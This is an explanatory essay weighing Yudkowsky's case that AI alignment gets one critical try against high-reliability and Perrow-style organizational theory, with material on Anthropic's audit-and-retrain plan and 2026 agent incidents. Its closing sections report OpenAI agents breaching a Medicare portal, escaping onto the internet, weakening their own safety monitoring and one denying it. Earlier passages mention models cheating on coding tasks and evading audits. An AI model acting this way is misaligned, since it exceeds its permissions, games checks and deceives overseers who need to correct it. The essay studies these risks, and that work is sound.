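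| Coordination | Several AIs working together | Rely less on AIs to restrain other AIs, and keep them from coordinating |
| Short-term correlation | Several AIs seeking power separately at around the same time | Harder, because stopping them from coordinating is not enough |
| Long-term correlation | Several AIs seeking power separately over a long period | Notice and correct each attempt in time |

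He thinks people might be able to avoid ever giving one AI this much power, and that they should try. It looks harder to keep a group of AIs from having that much power, because defending against a superintelligent hacker may take a superintelligent defender. Even AIs that never communicate might all act during the same war or disaster. Developers also may not know when a critical try is under way, so they can't plan to be most careful only then.

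Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, argued in an exchange with Yudkowsky that the dangerous situation might not differ from earlier ones in ways that matter. One commenter on *Irretrievability* thought that Yudkowsky expects a single important difference to be fatal, while Shlegeris must think either that it takes more than one or that such differences are less likely. Kokotajlo listed several differences that could matter. A new model may have a different design or training process, may recognize tests, and may change its mind after long discussions with thousands of copies of itself.

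In the same comments, Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, defended Yudkowsky. He collected quotations from Christiano, Carlsmith, Shlegeris and Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, and argued that all of them attacked a straw man to some degree. He wrote that the idea of a first critical try doesn't conflict with experiment, and that critics should grant it before explaining why they are more hopeful. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research was surprised, since he thought the critics had mostly accepted that there would be a critical try. He saw the dispute as being about how much of what researchers learn from weaker AIs will carry over, and he didn't think the essay could settle that. Another commenter went back to the 2022 text and rated Christiano's paraphrase a "25% strawman" and the other three 0%.

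Habryka is right that the two claims are separate, but Greenblatt's complaint is more damaging. Space probes and forts show that careful preparation can fall short, but we can't infer from them how often it will fall short with AI.

### Five rounds

Marks replied with a simple model in which each level of AI capability carries some chance of an irrecoverable catastrophe, and people can lower that chance by working with less capable AIs beforehand. They can study alignment in those AIs, use them for research, and strengthen the world's defenses. After a finite number of rounds, either the catastrophe happens or people hand over to AIs that can manage the rest safely.

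Suppose there are five rounds, each with a 10% risk. The chance of surviving them all is 0.9^5, or 59%. If preparation cuts the risk to 5% per round, the chance of survival rises to 77%, and at 2% it reaches 90%. Yudkowsky and Marks disagree about how far work on weaker systems lowers the risk in each round.

The rounds need not be independent, as long as each figure is the risk for people who survived the earlier rounds. But the risk may change from round to round. Surviving two rounds might show that a method works, which would make the third safer. Kokotajlo fears instead that each generation of AIs will design the next and people will understand less of what is going on, making it harder to tell whether a method works. He would give a single critical try about a two-thirds chance of success, and two independent tries at those odds would both succeed only 44% of the time. If companies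 keep racing, he puts the overall chance of failure at 80% or 90%.

He also suggested two ways to improve the odds. Developers can run realistic tests that the AI doesn't recognize as tests, so that the critical try is less of a first try. They can also make the try less critical by having enough monitoring and backup that a misaligned AI fails to take over.

### Catching and fixing misalignment

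Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* (2025) combines both ideas in a plan for AIs at about the level of human experts. It compares safeguards to the bumpers that keep a beginner's bowling ball out of the gutter. Developers train a model and audit it in many ways, such as examining its internal workings and trying to provoke bad behavior. If they find signs of misalignment, they look for the cause, rewind part of the training and try again. They keep monitoring the model after release. Anthropic had already done a little of this when it caught partly trained versions of Claude 3.7 cheating on coding tasks and partly fixed the problem by adjusting the training.

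The plan assumes that developers can detect dangerous misalignment before it does irreversible harm. Anthropic admits that repeating the loop may select for models that evade the audits. A handful of repetitions could be enough to produce such models if developers have only two or three weak audit methods, but with many excellent methods they might be able to repeat the loop thousands of times first.

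How much a passed audit shows depends heavily on how often training produces an aligned model. Suppose the audits catch 95% of misaligned models and pass every aligned one, models learn nothing about the audits, and the developer keeps retraining until a model passes. If 20% of training runs produce an aligned model, about one in six models that pass will be misaligned. If only 2% do, 71% of the models that pass the same audits will be misaligned.

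Wentworth describes how this can happen in an ordinary company. An executive pays programmers to reduce the number of error messages, so they stop reporting errors and the software fails silently. He thinks training AIs on human approval has the same effect, since it rewards mistakes that people overlook.

Anthropic expects the plan to start failing once AIs are substantially superhuman at reasoning, and hopes that human-level AIs will have helped find something better by then. If so, the plan could make the early rounds safer and leave people better prepared for the later ones, but it gives no assurance that superintelligence would be safe.

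Christiano has since become more worried about the time available. In November 2026, shortly after joining OpenAI's board, he gave a podcast interview in a personal capacity, Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026). He put the risk of AIs taking over or disempowering humanity within a year at closer to 10% than 1%, and significantly higher if developers go full speed ahead. Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026) reports that Christiano sees a 50% chance of disaster if they go as fast as they can. According to Patel's summary, Christiano thinks better training will help for the next few generations of models, but that no single current approach has more than a 50% chance of letting people control superintelligence.

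Christiano still hopes that AIs will help solve the problem, but he doubts that developers could notice in time that things were going wrong. He wants developers to pause work on better algorithms until they can protect their models and research from theft. Otherwise, somebody might steal a dangerous model while its developer was delaying it for further study.

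## Why a well-run organization could still fail, and how this differs from Perrow and high-reliability theory

Yudkowsky also argues that careful organizations succeed only at tasks they already understand. His main example is NASA's Mars Observer, a probe that launched in September 1992 and went silent eleven months later, three days before it was due to enter orbit. In *Irretrievability* he notes that NASA knew the relevant laws of physics, had flown earlier probes, could test this one in a vacuum chamber, and spent years thinking about what might go wrong with the $813 million mission. He says NASA came close to succeeding, while medieval alchemists never came close to making an immortality potion, and he thinks AI companies today are more like the alchemists.

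### What happened to the Mars Observer

In Yudkowsky's telling, fuel and oxidizer vapors leaked past a valve, built up in the feed lines and exploded when the engine restarted. The Mars Observer Mission Failure Investigation Board (1993), which NASA appointed, was less certain and gave a slightly different account. The engine was not due to fire for another 68 hours when the probe prepared to let high-pressure helium into its propellant tanks by setting off small explosive charges that opened valves. Its controllers worried that the shock would damage the transmitter, so they had the probe switch it off for ten minutes. They expected 14 minutes of silence, including four for the transmitter to warm up, but never heard from the probe again.

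With no wreckage and no data, the board examined 59 possible failures for any that could have permanently silenced the probe in those few minutes. It found no "smoking gun", but thought the most likely cause was that oxidizer had seeped past two check valves during the long cruise and condensed in cold tubing. The helium would then have pushed it into a line wet with fuel, and the two chemicals ignite on contact. A gram or two could have seeped through even if both valves were working. The board estimated that burning about 0.02 grams could heat a centimeter of the titanium tubing by 500°C, enough to remove nearly all its strength. But when researchers mixed the chemicals in similar tubing, most trials produced no surge in pressure, and the board still considered three other causes possible.

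The board concluded that the organization behind Mars Observer "failed in several areas", although Yudkowsky praises NASA's professionalism. The project began as a small modification of a production-line satellite. Over eight years its cost doubled and engineers changed many of its systems, yet managers kept the original fixed-price contract and kept trusting parts because they had worked in Earth orbit. An Earth satellite's propellant lines stay warm and get purged regularly, so a slow leak hardly matters. According to AIP's *Final Report Issued on Mars Observer Loss*, the first plan was to pressurize the tanks five days after launch, which would have left little time for a leak. When the board had the spare power unit opened, three of its ten main diodes were misaligned. Six diodes lacked a required insulating compound, though two sets of inspectors had approved them.

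The board could not tie these weaknesses directly to the loss, but they still make Mars Observer a poor example of an excellent organization failing. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory later measured the leak on Earth using valves of the same type, and somebody could have run that test before launch. Yudkowsky is right that no ground test reproduces eleven months in zero gravity, but the laboratory's test came close enough to give a warning. The case better supports the narrower claim that a good record under one set of conditions misled experienced engineers about another.

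It also contains an accident of the kind Perrow described. In September 1993, radio astronomers in two countries listened for a small separate beacon on the probe. Controllers had already sent commands to put the probe into safe mode, and nobody realized that the beacon could not switch on in that mode.

### The anti-aging virus

To make a general point about organizations, Yudkowsky imagines someone asking an aerospace engineer for a highly contagious virus that rewrites people's genomes to stop them aging, made safe by the same process that NASA uses for space probes. The engineer refuses, because nobody knows what a working virus of this kind would look like. A probe starts as a design that ought to work, for well-understood reasons, if nothing surprising happens. The reviews, tests and backups are there to deal with surprises, and they cannot supply a design that scientists don't have.

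Yudkowsky thinks part of an engineer's skill is turning down bad projects. A nuclear engineer will refuse to build a reactor that uses plain water as its only neutron absorber. Water also slows neutrons down, which helps the reaction along. It turns to steam as the reactor heats up, and nobody can add or remove it as fast as they can drop in a control rod.

An honest safety process would mostly lead the virus's makers to conclude that they did not have a safe virus and should not release it. So on Yudkowsky's account, a well-run AI developer could succeed by declining to build superintelligence. HRO scholars might fairly count this as a success for their theory, since even the lowest-ranking sailor on a carrier could halt flight operations. But an AI developer might have to wait for decades while its competitors carried on, whereas a carrier can resume flying once the deck is clear.

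How far the comparison holds depends on whether aligning a superintelligence is more like building a probe or building the virus. Developers have something to start from, since today's language models are useful and mostly do what people ask, whereas nobody has even a mediocre anti-aging virus. Yudkowsky replies that alchemists had working recipes too. He also offers a politer comparison to nineteenth-century metallurgists, who recorded which mixtures and temperatures gave good alloys without understanding their crystal structure.

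The comparison with metallurgists arguably helps Yudkowsky's opponents more than it helps him, since metallurgists did make dependable steel that way. However, they could tolerate many failed batches.

### What an adequate project would need

In *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects*, Yudkowsky says a competent project would have trustworthy command, strong security, a commitment to the common good, enough resources, the ability to keep dangerous discoveries from spreading, and staff who approach alignment with a security mindset. He wrote the draft in 2017, and MIRI released it in May 2022 after repeatedly failing to produce a revision it liked. In a comment on the post, MIRI's Rob Bensinger quoted a 2017 summary in which the institute said that no existing project met all its conditions.

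The same summary lists as a separate requirement that developers understand how their system breaks problems down and what each part of its computation is for, and that they change it only in ways that preserve this understanding. A company with admirable leaders and perfect security could still fail to meet this requirement. Nobody can explain a large language model in this way. MIRI expected that most kinds of AI could not be aligned afterward without delays of several years.

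At the time, MIRI hoped that an adequate project with a lead over its competitors would build an AI with only the capabilities needed to end the period of danger. Bensinger wrote that by 2022 Yudkowsky and Soares felt their own alignment research had failed, and that they knew of no new direction promising enough for them to pursue.

### Reactors and narrow margins

In chapter 10 of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares compare the problem to running a nuclear reactor, where things happen quickly and the margin for error is small. If each generation of neutrons were 0.1% larger than the last and took a ten-thousandth of a second, the reaction would grow about 22,000-fold in one second. But about 0.65% of the neutrons from uranium fission arrive seconds late. The reaction can't grow without them at that 0.1% rate, so it grows by only about 1% a second and operators have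 time to respond. Once each generation is more than about 0.65% larger than the last, the reaction can grow without the late neutrons, and it does so too fast for anyone to stop.

Perrow would call this tight coupling. Reactor engineers can at least calculate where the margin lies, but nobody has measured a comparable margin for AI. Yudkowsky notes in *Irretrievability* that even at Chernobyl, engineers had a written theory of why the reactor should not explode.

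### Three views of failure

*Irretrievability* mentions neither Perrow nor high-reliability organizations, so the comparison below rests on what each side wrote about its own subject.

| | Perrow | High-reliability theory | Yudkowsky |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Source of failure** | Small faults that interact in a complex, tightly coupled system | Small errors that people miss or allow to grow | A powerful search for results, in a system its makers do not understand |
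| **Can people survive it?** | Usually, but some accidents are catastrophic | They survive small errors and try never to have a large one | Not if it happens at a dangerous level of capability |
| **Redundancy** | Stops expected faults but adds complexity | Works well when people check one another | Adds little if the same search can defeat every layer |
| **What organizations can achieve** | Fewer accidents, but never none | Long periods with very few serious accidents | They can make a sound design work, or see that they lack one |
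| **Remedy** | Simplify, scale down or abandon the technology | Training, attention to small errors, authority to stop | Halt until people understand much more |

Perrow and Yudkowsky would both give up some technologies, but for different reasons. In Perrow's theory, accidents come from how a system's parts are connected, without anything trying to cause them, and better science would not prevent them permanently. Yudkowsky thinks that enough knowledge and time could in principle remove the danger. If researchers did learn to align a superintelligence, Perrow's problem would remain, because companies would still be running a complicated, fast-moving system that could fail in unforeseen ways. Simplifying the system would not reassure Yudkowsky if it still pursued the wrong goals.

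The HRO scholars studied technologies that people already knew how to operate and had operated thousands of times. The habits an organization learns from such work may not suit something new. The Mars Observer Mission Failure Investigation Board called the discipline and documentation suited to production-line spacecraft "basically incompatible" with those needed for a one-of-a-kind probe. High-reliability practice can still be useful for AI, but a company would have to do more than copy the habits of a carrier crew.

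### The case for better-run AI companies

The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich applied high-reliability theory to AI in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (2018). He argued that in high-risk uses, an AI and the people around it must together work as a high-reliability organization. In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside applied similar ideas to the companies that build AI, and recommended outside audits, several layers of defense and strong information security. They listed accidents caused by poor organization separately from loss of control over AIs, so they did not expect a good safety culture to replace alignment research.

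More recent work is less hopeful about the companies. Barkett and colleagues warn that a developer can follow its own safety processes into a catastrophe. *Are there lessons from high reliability engineering for AGI* is by a physicist whose colleagues built guidance systems for nuclear missiles and a sensor package to work inside the sun's corona. The physicist finds some truth in the case for high-reliability engineering, but thinks it is an indictment of OpenAI and the other groups racing to build AGI, not of the people who worry about extinction.

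Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute, disagrees with Yudkowsky more directly. The two debated for 90 minutes in August 2026. According to gustaf's *Transcript* (2026), Yudkowsky said that aligning superintelligence was beyond the reach of current human institutions "or their close neighbors". Irving held his hand high, which was how the debaters signaled strong disagreement.

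But Irving also told the 80,000 Hours podcast that although the leading companies' plans could work, nobody had a strong argument that they would. The companies train their models to have good character, use AIs to help supervise other AIs, and watch closely for bad behavior. All their evidence comes from systems that are not superintelligent, and Irving doubts how far it will carry over to systems that are. He once worked on a DeepMind model called Sparrow, which had learned to avoid racist statements when answering factual questions. After the team also trained it to write poetry, it readily wrote racist poems.

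He also described an experiment that fits Yudkowsky's argument well. At OpenAI, Beth Barnes had people debate the answers to physics problems in front of a judge who did not know them. The team hoped that honest debaters would beat liars, so that debate could be used to supervise AIs on questions that people could not check themselves. Barnes found flaws in the rules and fixed them one after another, as a good organization should. Then a liar won with an argument so long and complicated that neither debater could find the mistake in it. The team could not fix this problem, and Irving says researchers still have no good solution.

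Irving responded by cofounding Resolution, an organization that funds several lines of research at once because nobody knows which will succeed. It studies theoretical obstacles that may not appear in today's models, and hopes to show companies which training methods avoid them. Irving accepts that the design is missing but thinks existing institutions might find it. Yudkowsky's virus example shows why they need the design, but doesn't show that they will fail to find it in time.

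### The incidents of 2026

Incidents involving OpenAI's agents in 2026 provided some evidence for both sides. In June, an agent broke into an Australian Medicare data portal. The government learned of this only in September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but said the incident was "completely unacceptable". In October, OpenAI disclosed two cases in which agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied it, according to ABC News in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026).

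These were not isolated incidents. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien write in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (2026) that agents began breaking loose inside OpenAI in May, soon reached the internet, and were hacking other companies by July. OpenAI gave a partial account at the end of that month, and in August outsiders learned that things had been much worse.

Defenders of ordinary reliability can point out that everyone survived and that investigators could study what happened. Much of what went wrong was also familiar. A company with the habits of a good aircraft carrier crew would have told the Australian government in June and would not have let an agent alter the system monitoring it. If these are the failures that matter, better organization would help a great deal.

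The monitoring cases are harder to explain that way. OpenAI said the behavior might be a "benign" excess of persistence, but admitted that it had no satisfying explanation. The company can and should forbid agents to touch the monitors, but without knowing why they did so, it can't be sure what they will try next. People could catch these agents and recover, which may not be true of a much stronger AI.

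### MIRI's proposed halt

MIRI no longer hopes that one well-run project will keep everyone safe. It wants governments to enforce an international halt to the development of superintelligence, and to act soon, because it is reluctant to rule out AI more capable than any human within a year or two. In their book, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest banning anyone from running more than about eight of the most advanced chips of 2024 without international monitoring. If a country refused to shut down an illegal data center, they think other countries should destroy it as a last resort.

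A halt would also need reliable organizations, but their job would be more familiar. Inspectors know how to count equipment and visit buildings, and they could learn from missing a small violation. Research is the harder problem, because if better algorithms let developers do more with fewer chips, the limit would have to keep falling, and inspectors would eventually be looking for very small clusters.

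Irving also wants AI development to slow down, and told 80,000 Hours that the right time was "now", or some time ago. He would welcome a treaty with audits and inspections, but expects progress to continue under any slowdown. He sees more value than MIRI does in a shorter pause. The training methods that turn out to be safe might be two to ten times slower than the dangerous ones, and companies in a race could not use them without falling behind. Even a little government pressure might change that. Irving thinks persuading fewer than ten people could be enough to bring about a slowdown.
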